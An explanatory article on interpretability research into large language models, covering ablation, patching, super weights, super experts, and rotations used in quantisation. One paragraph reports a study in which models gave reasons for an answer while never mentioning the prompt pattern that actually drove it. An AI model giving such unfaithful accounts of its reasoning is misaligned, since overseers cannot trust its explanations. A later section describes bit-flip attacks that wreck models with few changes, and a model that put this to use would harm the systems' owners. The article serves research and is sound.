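# Why large language models are hard to interpret, and what changing their parameters can and cannot explain

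## Why knowing every parameter does not explain an answer

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. How it does this depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The people who build a model can read and change any parameter, but they usually cannot say why the model gave one answer and not another. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by examining and altering the model's internal parts.

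In Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who spent a dozen years at Google, contrasts language models with ordinary software. If a website drops in Google's search ranking, someone at Google will have a good idea why. For language models, he says, "there is no such understanding," even among the people building them.

### From prompt to answer

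Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a stack of similar layers. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which Bau's group has used, illustrates the parts of a transformer. The sizes below come from gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters OpenAI published in 2025.

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical program cuts this prompt into six, one for each word. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a stored list of numbers, and the program copies the six lists it needs. These copies start the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. According to OpenAI's documentation, each list in gpt-oss holds 2,880 numbers, so the prompt takes up 6 × 2,880 = 17,280 numbers at any depth.

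Each layer makes two additions to the residual stream. One comes from the attention block, the only place where information moves from one token to another. The block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's list by stored numbers to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. At the last token, "of", the head compares that token's query with the keys of all six tokens and turns the scores into fractions that sum to one. It then averages the six values, weighted by those fractions, multiplies the average by more stored numbers, and adds the result to the list for "of". The larger the fraction for "Jordan", the more of what the head adds at "of" comes from "Jordan".

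The layer's other addition comes from its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which handles each token separately. The hidden units of this block are the model's neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes one number,

a = f(w_in · x + b),

and adds a × w_out to the token's list. Here x is the token's current list, rescaled to a standard size. The dot means "multiply matching entries and sum", and f is a fixed function that turns most negative inputs into something close to zero. In gpt-oss the arrangement is more elaborate. Each MLP block consists of 128 separate "experts", and a small extra component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The experts hold more than 90 percent of the model's parameters.

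After the last layer, the program multiplies the list for "of" by one more stored table and gets a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three candidates, with logits of 14 for "basketball", 12 for "baseball" and 11 for "football". The program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. This imaginary model would answer "baseball" about one time in nine, even though the parameters and the prompt stay the same.

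In the formula for the neuron, w_in, b and w_out are parameters, which are the same for every prompt, while x and a are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. Nearly all parameters are weights, meaning they multiply a signal, as w_in and w_out do. A researcher can edit parameters or activations, but an edit to an activation affects only a single run, while an edit to a parameter persists and can affect every later prompt.

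### What a complete record leaves out

Suppose a researcher saves all the parameters and every activation from the run on the Jordan prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode in every neuron. This record would still not explain the model's answer, for several reasons.

The most obvious reason is size. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters to process each token, according to OpenAI's count for a version with the same design. Someone checking one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need about 160 years to check the work for a single token.

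A complete record of a model's calculations on one prompt is of little help in predicting its answer to the next. Anyone with the parameters can run the model on the new prompt, but they learn the answer only by running it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write the whole model as a single enormous function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating such a restatement, whether in terms of matrix multiplication or next-word prediction, as if it settled what mechanisms are at work.

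Anyone can derive the logits exactly from the parameters and the prompt, but the derivation treats every number alike. It doesn't show that "Jordan" mattered a great deal to the answer and "the" perhaps hardly at all. The derivation does satisfy an older, respectable view in the philosophy of science, on which explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and starting conditions, but even someone who holds that view should be dissatisfied with this omission. Millière and Buckner prefer a mechanistic view, on which an explanation has to identify the parts of a system, what each part does and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

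Nobody can look up what a parameter is for, as one might in a well-documented program, because nobody chose its value. Training starts from random numbers. The model predicts the next word of some text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares training to growing a tomato, which a gardener can do by watering and weeding without knowing how the plant works.

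Another reason usually given is that many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). By late 2026, researchers disputed how far this hypothesis holds.

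Researchers can get more out of a record than a reader could. One method is probing, in which they train a second, smaller model to predict some property of the input from the first model's activations. Kenneth Li of Harvard and colleagues trained a language model on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could then recover the positions of the disks from the model's activations, so the activations contained that information. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to a pond. If block letters that spell a word are thrown in, someone with good enough instruments might reconstruct the word from the ripples, though the pond does nothing with it.

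### Explanations as differences

Each of these cases lacks an account of what would have been different under other conditions. Such accounts are central to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, called interventionism, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system. As they state the theory, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, with all other variables held fixed. This distinguishes causes from things that merely accompany an effect. For example, a falling barometer reliably precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

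The theory applies even when nobody examines the model's internals. In 2023 Sam Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues gave language models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. A final question asked whether it was plausible that the soccer player Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the 18". The correct answer was B, plausible, because soccer has an 18-yard box. The chatbot chose B when it was asked only this question, but after the earlier questions it chose A and wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. Scientific American reports that the models almost never mentioned the pattern of A's. Removing the earlier questions changed the answer, so the pattern is part of the explanation, whatever reasons the model gave. Researchers therefore cannot simply ask a model to explain itself.

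That explanation covers only the prompt. To find out which internal parts of the model matter, researchers intervene on them, and two especially common methods are ablation and patching. In ablation, they remove a part, usually by setting it to zero, and see what changes. In patching, they replace an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input. Bau's group used patching on the Jordan prompt. They recorded the activations while the model answered "basketball", then ran it on "blah blah blah plays the sport of", which produced a different answer. They copied recorded activations into the second run, in various combinations, until the model answered "basketball" again. The activations that restore the answer mark places in the network that matter for it.

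Woodward's definition requires only that some possible change to X would make a difference. Almost every weight used in a run meets this condition, because a big enough change to it would move the logits at least a little. A list of five billion causes is no more useful than a list of five billion multiplications. The informative findings are about particular changes and the size of their effects.

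### Completing the question

The natural question to ask about a parameter is whether the model's performance would change if the parameter were different. This question has no yes-or-no answer until the person asking it specifies which parameters to change, what values to give them, how to measure performance, which inputs to use, and whether to freeze or retrain the rest of the model.

A researcher might change one weight, all the weights of a neuron or an entire layer, and the effects of small changes need not add up to the effect of a large one. Researchers have found models with many separate groups of components that do exactly the same thing. If a model has two such groups, removing either one may do no harm even though removing both destroys the ability. Testing parts one at a time can therefore miss important ones, and it is slow when there are billions of them. Williams and colleagues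 doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a model into parts. They think the useful division depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

The effect of changing a weight depends just as much on its new value. A weight of 0.8 could become 0, 0.79 or −0.8, and a model that still works well after one of these changes may fail badly after another. Researchers often choose zero because it removes the connection, but this is a large change if the weight was far from zero.

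If some change lowers the score of "basketball" from 14 to 13 in the earlier example with three imaginary logits, "basketball" is still the most likely token. A test that records only the model's top choice therefore shows no effect, even though the token's probability has dropped from 84 to 67 percent. Researchers often use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. For a single token, loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If that token was "basketball", the loss has risen from 0.17 to 0.41 nats.

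The choice of inputs can reverse the answer. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, each token uses about 5.1 billion parameters, so the six tokens of the Jordan prompt can use at most about 31 billion, even if no two tokens share any. That leaves more than 80 billion of the 117 billion unused, most of them in experts that the router did not select. If we set all the weights in one such expert to zero and leave the rest of the model alone, the next-token loss on the Jordan prompt stays exactly the same, because none of those weights entered the calculation. On a large sample of other text, including passages that the router does send through this expert, the loss changes, even though the other four choices are the same.

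Freezing the rest of the model means that all other parameters keep their values, while the activations downstream of the change come out however they come out. Retraining lets the other parameters adjust. To see the difference, imagine a tiny model that should output twice its input x and does so by adding w₁x and w₂x, with both weights equal to 1. Set w₁ to zero and freeze w₂, and the output is half what it should be. Retrain w₂ and it moves to 2, after which the output is right again. With the rest frozen, the experimenter learns what this particular trained model relies on. With retraining, the experimenter learns whether a model of this design needs the weight at all. (Asking what would have happened to one particular past answer is a further kind of question, the highest of the three levels into which the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions.)

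### Which models outsiders can change

All of these experiments require access to the parameters, and OpenAI does not publish those of the models behind ChatGPT. It does publish the parameters of some other models, called open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (The Decoder, *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*). Neither is available in ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the details of the company's most advanced models remained secret.

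Later open releases have been more specialised. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) announced two versions of gpt-oss that classify text according to a safety policy. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, OpenAI also offers a privacy filter that labels parts of a text and circuit-sparsity, a language model with only 0.4 billion parameters. OpenAI's main models have stayed closed. GPT-6 began to reach ChatGPT users around the world in October 2026, and OpenAI's release page does not describe any of the models announced between July and early November of that year as open-weight.

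OpenAI has given safety as its reason for secrecy, and Bau has criticised the company for it. The leading laboratories also keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors would train cheaper models to imitate them, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank brief from October 2026. Outside researchers therefore experiment on open-weight models or on small ones that they train themselves. Only people with access to the models in ChatGPT could test how far these findings apply to them.

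## One weight whose removal ruins a model

A researcher can delete almost any single weight in a large language model with hardly any effect. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception. When the team set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open-weight Meta model with about 6.7 billion parameters, the model could no longer write sensible text. They called this weight a super weight. They kept all the other weights fixed and measured performance on ordinary text and standard tests, so the experiment specifies the details that a question about parameters leaves open.

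### Finding the weight

Nobody could try 6.7 billion deletions one by one. Yu and colleagues instead ran the model once, on a single prompt, and looked at one matrix in each layer. This matrix, down_proj (for "down projection"), holds the outgoing weights of all the neurons in the layer's MLP block. If x_k is the activation of neuron k, and W_jk is the weight that connects this neuron to position j of the residual stream, then the block adds to position j the sum

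y_j = W_j1 · x_1 + W_j2 · x_2 + W_j3 · x_3 + …

In Llama-7B the sum has 11,008 terms, one for each neuron, and usually many of them contribute. But if x_k and W_jk are both far larger than the other inputs and weights in the sum, their product makes up nearly all of y_j. Such a weight therefore comes with a spike at position k in the matrix's input and another at position j in its output.

Yu and colleagues plotted the largest input and the largest output for every layer. Both spiked in layer 2 (the third layer, counting from zero), the input at neuron 7003 and the output at position 3968. These positions identify the weight as `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`, which anyone who has downloaded the model can change. They then zeroed the weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared.

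Llama-7B has one super weight. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three, but Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has six. They write that super weights always sit in an early layer, although their list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. The versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 that were trained further as chatbots have super weights at the same coordinates as the originals.

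### Before and after

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tests and perplexity on samples of text. Perplexity is the constant e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The table gives their results for Llama-7B, with the loss calculated from the perplexity.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Loss (nats) |
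|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 | 1.74 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 | 7.10 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.08 | 1.81 |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 50.1 | 721 | 6.58 |

Perplexity rose by a factor of about 214 on Wikipedia text and 108 on a sample of web pages. These increases are severe, but smaller than the "3 orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. On the multiple-choice tests, the damaged model scored slightly better on average than the roughly 30 percent expected from guessing. On the only test without answer choices, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent.

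The third row of the table is the control. Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, some of them larger than the super weight itself. The loss rose by 0.07 nats, against 5.36 for the super weight alone. Size therefore doesn't explain the effect, and neither does the number of weights changed. (With the right coordinated rotation, one can even change every weight in some matrices and leave all the answers as they were.)

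The effect of changing the super weight also depends on its new value. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0 and 3 and found that a modest increase did no harm. The best setting raised average accuracy by 0.4 points. The model does depend on this weight, but that claim describes the effect of a large change in one direction.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models at the coordinates Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down_proj matrices and saw no effect. This is weak evidence for their view that the phenomenon isn't universal, because the control in Llama-7B had already shown that very large weights can be harmless, and they did not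 search these five models for activation spikes.

### How one number reaches every word

Neuron 7003 takes an unusually large value at one token, usually the first in the text. Like other neurons in Llama, it multiplies two weighted sums, and the product is already large when it reaches down_proj. The super weight there amplifies it, and the MLP block adds the result to position 3968 of the residual stream.

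Yu and colleagues call this number a super activation. Other researchers had already noticed activations this large but had not traced them to particular weights. The number can survive because later layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. In Llama-7B, it keeps the same size and position through the layers that follow, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shrinks the activation by 75 percent, which shows that the weight helps cause it.

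Deleting the super weight makes very common words and punctuation marks more likely in the output. Over 500 prompts, "the" became about twice as probable, the full stop five times and the comma ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, but without the super weight the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses stopwords, which are frequent words that carry little meaning.

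They don't trace the steps in between, but they did test how much of the damage comes from losing the super activation. They deleted the weight, restored the activation by hand in the layer where it first appears, and report that this recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores behind it match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The other five give about 31 percent. Measured by the model's loss, the recovery is only about 10 percent. So most of the damage must have another cause, perhaps the removal of the weight's smaller effects on other tokens, which the repair did not restore.

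### Critical neurons and super experts

Two papers at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, describe searches for larger parts whose removal ruins a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for "critical neurons". They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them from the top down until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the neurons they found are in down_proj, where super weights also sit, so they may not be the hidden units of an MLP block that "neurons" usually means.

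In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues say that breaking a model takes 3 to 10 parameters. Six of the 21 models in their paper needed more, and one needed 45, but these are still tiny numbers for models of up to 72 billion parameters. One of the models that broke was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Subramanian and colleagues had found unharmed after they zeroed its two largest weights. The model does have a few parameters it depends on, but choosing weights by size didn't find them.

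Qin and colleagues zeroed every possible subset of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which normally has a perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any one of them left perplexity below 19, and zeroing any three left it below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Qin and colleagues also report that three of the largest models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the damage, including multiple-choice ones where guessing should earn some points. For one of these, MMLU-Pro, they accepted only replies in the exact form "The answer is (X)". A zero there shows that the model could no longer write that sentence, but not whether any of its knowledge survived.

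Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models, the design that gpt-oss uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Three of them, in layers 1, 2 and 3, build up the same kind of enormous activation in stages. Skipping these three cut the model's average score on reasoning tests from 69.4 to 4.0. Skipping three randomly chosen experts changed almost nothing.

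Su and colleagues also suggest that the loss of attention sinks may be the missing step between removing the super experts and ruining the model. In many language models, attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, regardless of what it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention fractions must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and a common interpretation is that the sink harmlessly absorbs the surplus. After Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3, the sink lost about 90 percent of its attention in most layers. Yu and colleagues had tested their own models and found that the sinks persisted without the super weight. The two results come from models with different designs, and the mechanism may differ between them.

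How damaging a removal appears in these experiments depends on the measure. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, yet Subramanian and colleagues found that it still answered 60.5 percent of the questions correctly on a four-choice science test, down from 73.3 percent. Removing ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but cut its average score on reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8. The science test only requires a model to rank four given answers, while a reasoning model has to write out the steps that lead to an answer. Su and colleagues found that Qwen3 without its super experts repeated itself on nearly every maths problem until it hit the length limit.

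### Models that are harder to break

Some mixture-of-experts models seem to have no such weak point. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic's blog, Wesel (2025) applied Yu and colleagues' method to several of them. Every model had activation spikes, but zeroing the suspect weights made only Qwen3 incoherent. The weights responsible were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Some spikes appeared only with the single demonstration prompt and vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 prompts, so a single run can flag the wrong weights.

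The company blog post is weak evidence by itself, but *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms it. Ali and colleagues searched three models for super experts. In Moonlight they found no sudden jump in the activations. In OLMoE a relaxed version of the test identified one candidate, but removing it lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, which is within the noise. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, sending tokens away from two of the 1,664 experts lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, more than removing half of the model's experts by a careful method did.

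It isn't clear why some models don't have this weakness. Wesel suggests that training usually penalises a router for sending too many tokens to the same experts, which keeps any one expert from becoming indispensable, and that this penalty was looser in Qwen3's training. Wesel acknowledges that testing this would require expensive training runs.

### If the model may relearn

All of these experiments kept the other parameters frozen, so they don't show whether a model could learn to work without the missing part.

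An independent researcher tried this on OLMo-1B with a laptop. Zeroing one of the model's two super weights raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean". The researcher then froze the damaged model and trained only a patch of 8,192 numbers, added to the row of down_proj that had contained the super weight, to match the intact model's output probabilities. After 400 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing 93 percent of the increase in loss, measured in nats, and the model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

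Training spread the correction over many entries of the row rather than restoring the old weight, and the model got much worse again when the researcher kept only the 16 largest. So OLMo-1B can work without this weight at its old value, but the repair doesn't show whether it can work without the super activation. The patch could write only to the residual-stream position that the super weight had fed, and may well have rebuilt the same huge number there from other neurons. The model's other super weight, which feeds the same position, was also still in place. This was a single run on a small model.

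In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues trained the supposedly important weights instead of removing them, keeping the rest of the model frozen, to see whether these weights were a good place to teach it something new. OLMo-1B scored 60.7 percent on the science test before this training. Training between 100 and 8,192 of these weights lowered its score to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised its score to 64.2 percent.

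The comparison with random weights rests on one run. The label "super weights" is also inaccurate. Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 weights in the smallest set must be something else, and Subramanian and colleagues describe choosing them by size. Their results show that adjusting only a model's largest weights ruins it. That is enough to support their main conclusion, that a weight's importance to what a model already does is no sign that it can be usefully trained on its own.

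### Necessary for everything

Suppose that Llama-7B completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". If the super weight had been zero, the answer would very probably have been different, so the weight is a cause of the answer by James Woodward's definition. But it is a cause of "cold" after "Winter is" in the same way, and of nearly everything else that the model writes. It does not explain why the model answers "basketball" rather than "baseball", because no known change to it makes the model answer "baseball" instead. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen does not explain why one house burned and the others on the street did not, since they all had it.

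The super weight helps explain why Llama-7B produces meaningful words at all, rather than drifting into "the" and commas. Explaining a particular answer requires a part with a more specific function, such as one that affects answers about Jordan but not answers about the weather.

A deletion that harms everything a model writes will still harm some topics more than others, so the most affected topic may not reveal a specific function. In the OLMo-1B test, the tokens most affected by the deletion included some about lobsters, crabs and the North Sea, and the researcher tentatively suggested that the super weight served a "marine" concept. This seems unlikely, given that the damaged model could barely write English.

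Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of injuries to it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested that reasoning on a machine whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, running three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The super weight is like one of those 1,560, because learning that every game needs a transistor doesn't explain how any particular game works.

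That left 385 transistors whose removal stopped one or two of the games and spared the rest. Removing some of them stopped only Donkey Kong. Individual transistors carry out simple steps in circuits such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, but the games use those circuits differently. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Even a deletion that spoils one behaviour and leaves the others intact doesn't, by itself, show what the deleted part was for.

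## Changing every weight without changing any answer

The experiments on super weights involve deleting a single weight, but there is some reason to doubt that one weight is a natural thing to delete. Many different sets of parameter values compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to the parameters that never changes the function. Where a model has such symmetries, the value of one parameter means little without the values of the others.

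### Reordering and rescaling neurons

An MLP block adds up its neurons' contributions, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the result. If a researcher swaps neurons 7003 and 12 in layer 2 of Llama-7B, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, every answer stays the same, but the super weight that Yu and colleagues found at [3968, 7003] moves to [3968, 12]. The block has 11,008 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits.

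Unlike reordering, which changes only the neurons' labels, rescaling changes the sizes of the weights. If a neuron's fixed function f is ReLU, it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. A researcher can therefore multiply the neuron's incoming weights and its constant b by ten, divide its outgoing weights by ten, and leave the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same rule for any positive factor.

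In the simplest case, the neuron has one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, and contributes v · ReLU(w · x). The table compares, at x = 1, two versions of the neuron that compute the same function.

| Change | Output if w = 1, v = 1 | Output if w = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to w | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Add 0.1 to v | 1.1 | 2 |
| Increase w by 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.1 |
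| Set w to zero | 0 | 0 |

Adding 0.1 to w changes the output by 0.1 × v, so the effect is ten times smaller in the second version, even though both versions give the same output for every input. The effect of adding a fixed amount to a weight therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Changing a weight by a percentage or deleting it has the same effect in both versions, which is an argument for setting weights to zero when testing them.

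A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, after applying f to only one of them. We can rescale the other freely if we adjust the outgoing weights to match. We can therefore make the super weight in Llama-7B as large or as small as we like without changing the model's answers, and doing so would change a list of its 7,000 largest weights. The sizes in a trained model aren't random, though, because training procedures commonly penalise large weights. Such a penalty favours w = v = 1 among all the pairs whose product is 1, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. Weight sizes may therefore reflect how training went, but other sizes could give the same function.

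### Rotating the residual stream

Deletion is safe from rescaling because zero times anything is still zero. It isn't safe from rotation, which mixes the positions of the residual stream while keeping the overall length of the list the same. In a stream of only two numbers, one rotation replaces (a, b) with

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

The rotation turns the list (3, 1) into about (2.83, 1.41). (Strictly, it also includes a reflection, but the literature still calls it a rotation.) A neuron with incoming weights (2, 1) computes 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 from the original list. If the researcher rotates the weights too, they become about (2.12, 0.71). All four numbers have changed, but the neuron now computes 2.83 × 2.12 + 1.41 × 0.71, which is again 7.

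The same thing works in a full model because the layers only take weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream and add new numbers to it. If a researcher applies matching rotations to the weights used for each operation, the numbers in the stream are rotated, but the layers compute the same results from them as before.

The one obstacle is normalisation, the step that brings a token's list to a standard size before each block. In Llama and similar models this step divides the list by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't affect. But it then multiplies every position by a separate learned number, called a gain. Mixing the positions before applying the gains gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, remove the obstacle by multiplying the gains into the weights that come next. In their notation, a matrix W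 that takes its input from the stream becomes

Qᵀ · diag(α) · W,

where diag(α) applies the gains, Q is the rotation and Qᵀ is its inverse. The gains themselves are then all 1, and the normalisation step treats every position alike.

*ConQuR* (2026) explains that the same rotation has to be applied throughout the network because all layers share one residual stream. Every weight matrix in Llama-7B either takes its input from the stream or adds its output to it. One rotation can therefore change virtually all of the model's parameters without changing its answers, apart from tiny rounding errors. Many such rotations are possible, since a stream of width 4,096 allows about 8.4 million independent angles.

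### Why engineers rotate models

Engineers use rotation when they compress models by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. In a simple version, the program divides the largest number in a token's list by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every number to a multiple of that step. If the largest number is 70 and the rest are around 1, the step is 10 and all the rest round to zero. A suitable rotation spreads the 70 over 4,096 positions, so that it contributes only about 1.1 to each, and the step can be much smaller.

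*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 methods of this general kind. The table gives some of the results Jokar collected for Meta's Llama models, with weights, activations, and stored keys and values all reduced to 4 bits.

| Version | Perplexity, Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 5.47 | 79.95 |
| SmoothQuant (rescaling only) | 83.12 | not given |
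| QuaRot (fixed rotation) | 6.10 | 70.45 |
| SpinQuant (learned rotation) | 5.96 | 71.66 |
| FlatQuant (learned mixing of a more general kind) | 5.78 | 78.58 |

The comparison is a little unfair to SmoothQuant, which used a cruder rounding method. With that method, QuaRot's perplexity was 8.56, still far better than SmoothQuant's 83.12. The figures also come from FlatQuant's developers, so FlatQuant's real lead may be smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues report that QuaRot cut the peak memory of one Llama 2 70B layer by a factor of up to 3.89.

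Rounding slightly changes nearly every number in the model, and its effect depends on which of the equivalent versions the engineer starts from. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made 100 versions of Llama 2 7B by applying a different random rotation to each. At full precision, all 100 compute what the original computes. After rounding to 4 bits, the best version scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on reasoning tests. The researchers therefore used a learned rotation, which brought the rounded model within 2.9 points of the original.

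Rotation doesn't always help. In MXFP4, the 4-bit format of most of gpt-oss-120b's weights, each small block of numbers shares a scale that must be a power of two. Jokar reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 62.9 percent in this format with QuaRot's rotation, compared with 69.3 percent with plain rounding. Rotating only within each block of 32 numbers raised accuracy to 70.5 percent. Jokar could not explain this contrast. Meta has released a compressed Llama model that uses SpinQuant's rotations, while OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b's weights without rotation.

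### What happens to a super weight

Rotation also changes what deleting a weight means. The residual stream of Llama-7B has 4,096 positions, and the super weight w connects neuron 7003 to one of them. A convenient rotation uses a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is 1/64 or −1/64 at this width, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. After the rotation, the super weight is spread across the neuron's connections to all 4,096 positions and contributes w/64 or −w/64 to each.

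Suppose a researcher now sets one of these 4,096 entries to zero. If we ignore what the neuron's other weights contribute to that entry, this removes w/64 from one rotated position. Rotating back to the original model multiplies the change by 1/64 again, so the super weight shrinks by w/4,096, or about 0.02 percent, and each of the neuron's other outgoing weights shifts by the same amount. This should do almost no harm. To reproduce the original deletion, the researcher would have to subtract the right share, w/64 or −w/64, from each of the 4,096 entries at once.

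After the rotation, the model still depends on the same connection, so the dependence is real, but whether the connection is a single number depends on the coordinates. Yu and colleagues' search would also have trouble finding the connection, because the rotation flattens the output spike that the search relies on.

This is a derivation, and the nearest published test damaged a weight rather than deleting it. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) study hardware faults that flip single bits in memory. They flipped the sign bit of one weight in an attention block of Llama 2 7B, using a version with 8-bit weights, and perplexity rose from 5.18 to about 21,800. They then worked out how to reproduce the same disturbance in a model whose weights they had rotated with a Hadamard matrix. This took 12,264 bit changes across 4,095 weights and raised perplexity to about 17,700. The number of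 weights almost exactly matches the derivation, and the damage is of the same order as in the unrotated model.

Liu and Chen also attacked the rotated models, searching again for the most harmful bits in each one. Without rotation, between 2 and 18 bit flips were enough to push the perplexity of all eight models they tested above 100. With the Hadamard rotation, five of the eight stayed below 100 even after 100 flips, while the three smallest passed it after 40, 43 and 80. Rotation therefore makes it much harder, but not impossible, to ruin a model by changing a few weights. These attacks don't directly test the deletion of a super weight, because a bit flip adds a large error instead of removing a weight's contribution, and none of the flips involved a known super weight. A direct test would be to rotate Llama-7B and zero the entries of the affected column one at a time.

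Other changes of coordinates besides rotations also scatter a super weight. Engineers sometimes compress a matrix by approximating it as a sum of simple patterns, starting with the strongest. A matrix with only one nonzero entry is a single pattern of this kind, but *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that restoring a super weight took at least 1,500 of the full matrix's own patterns. A layer without a super weight gave similar results, so the difficulty isn't specific to super weights.

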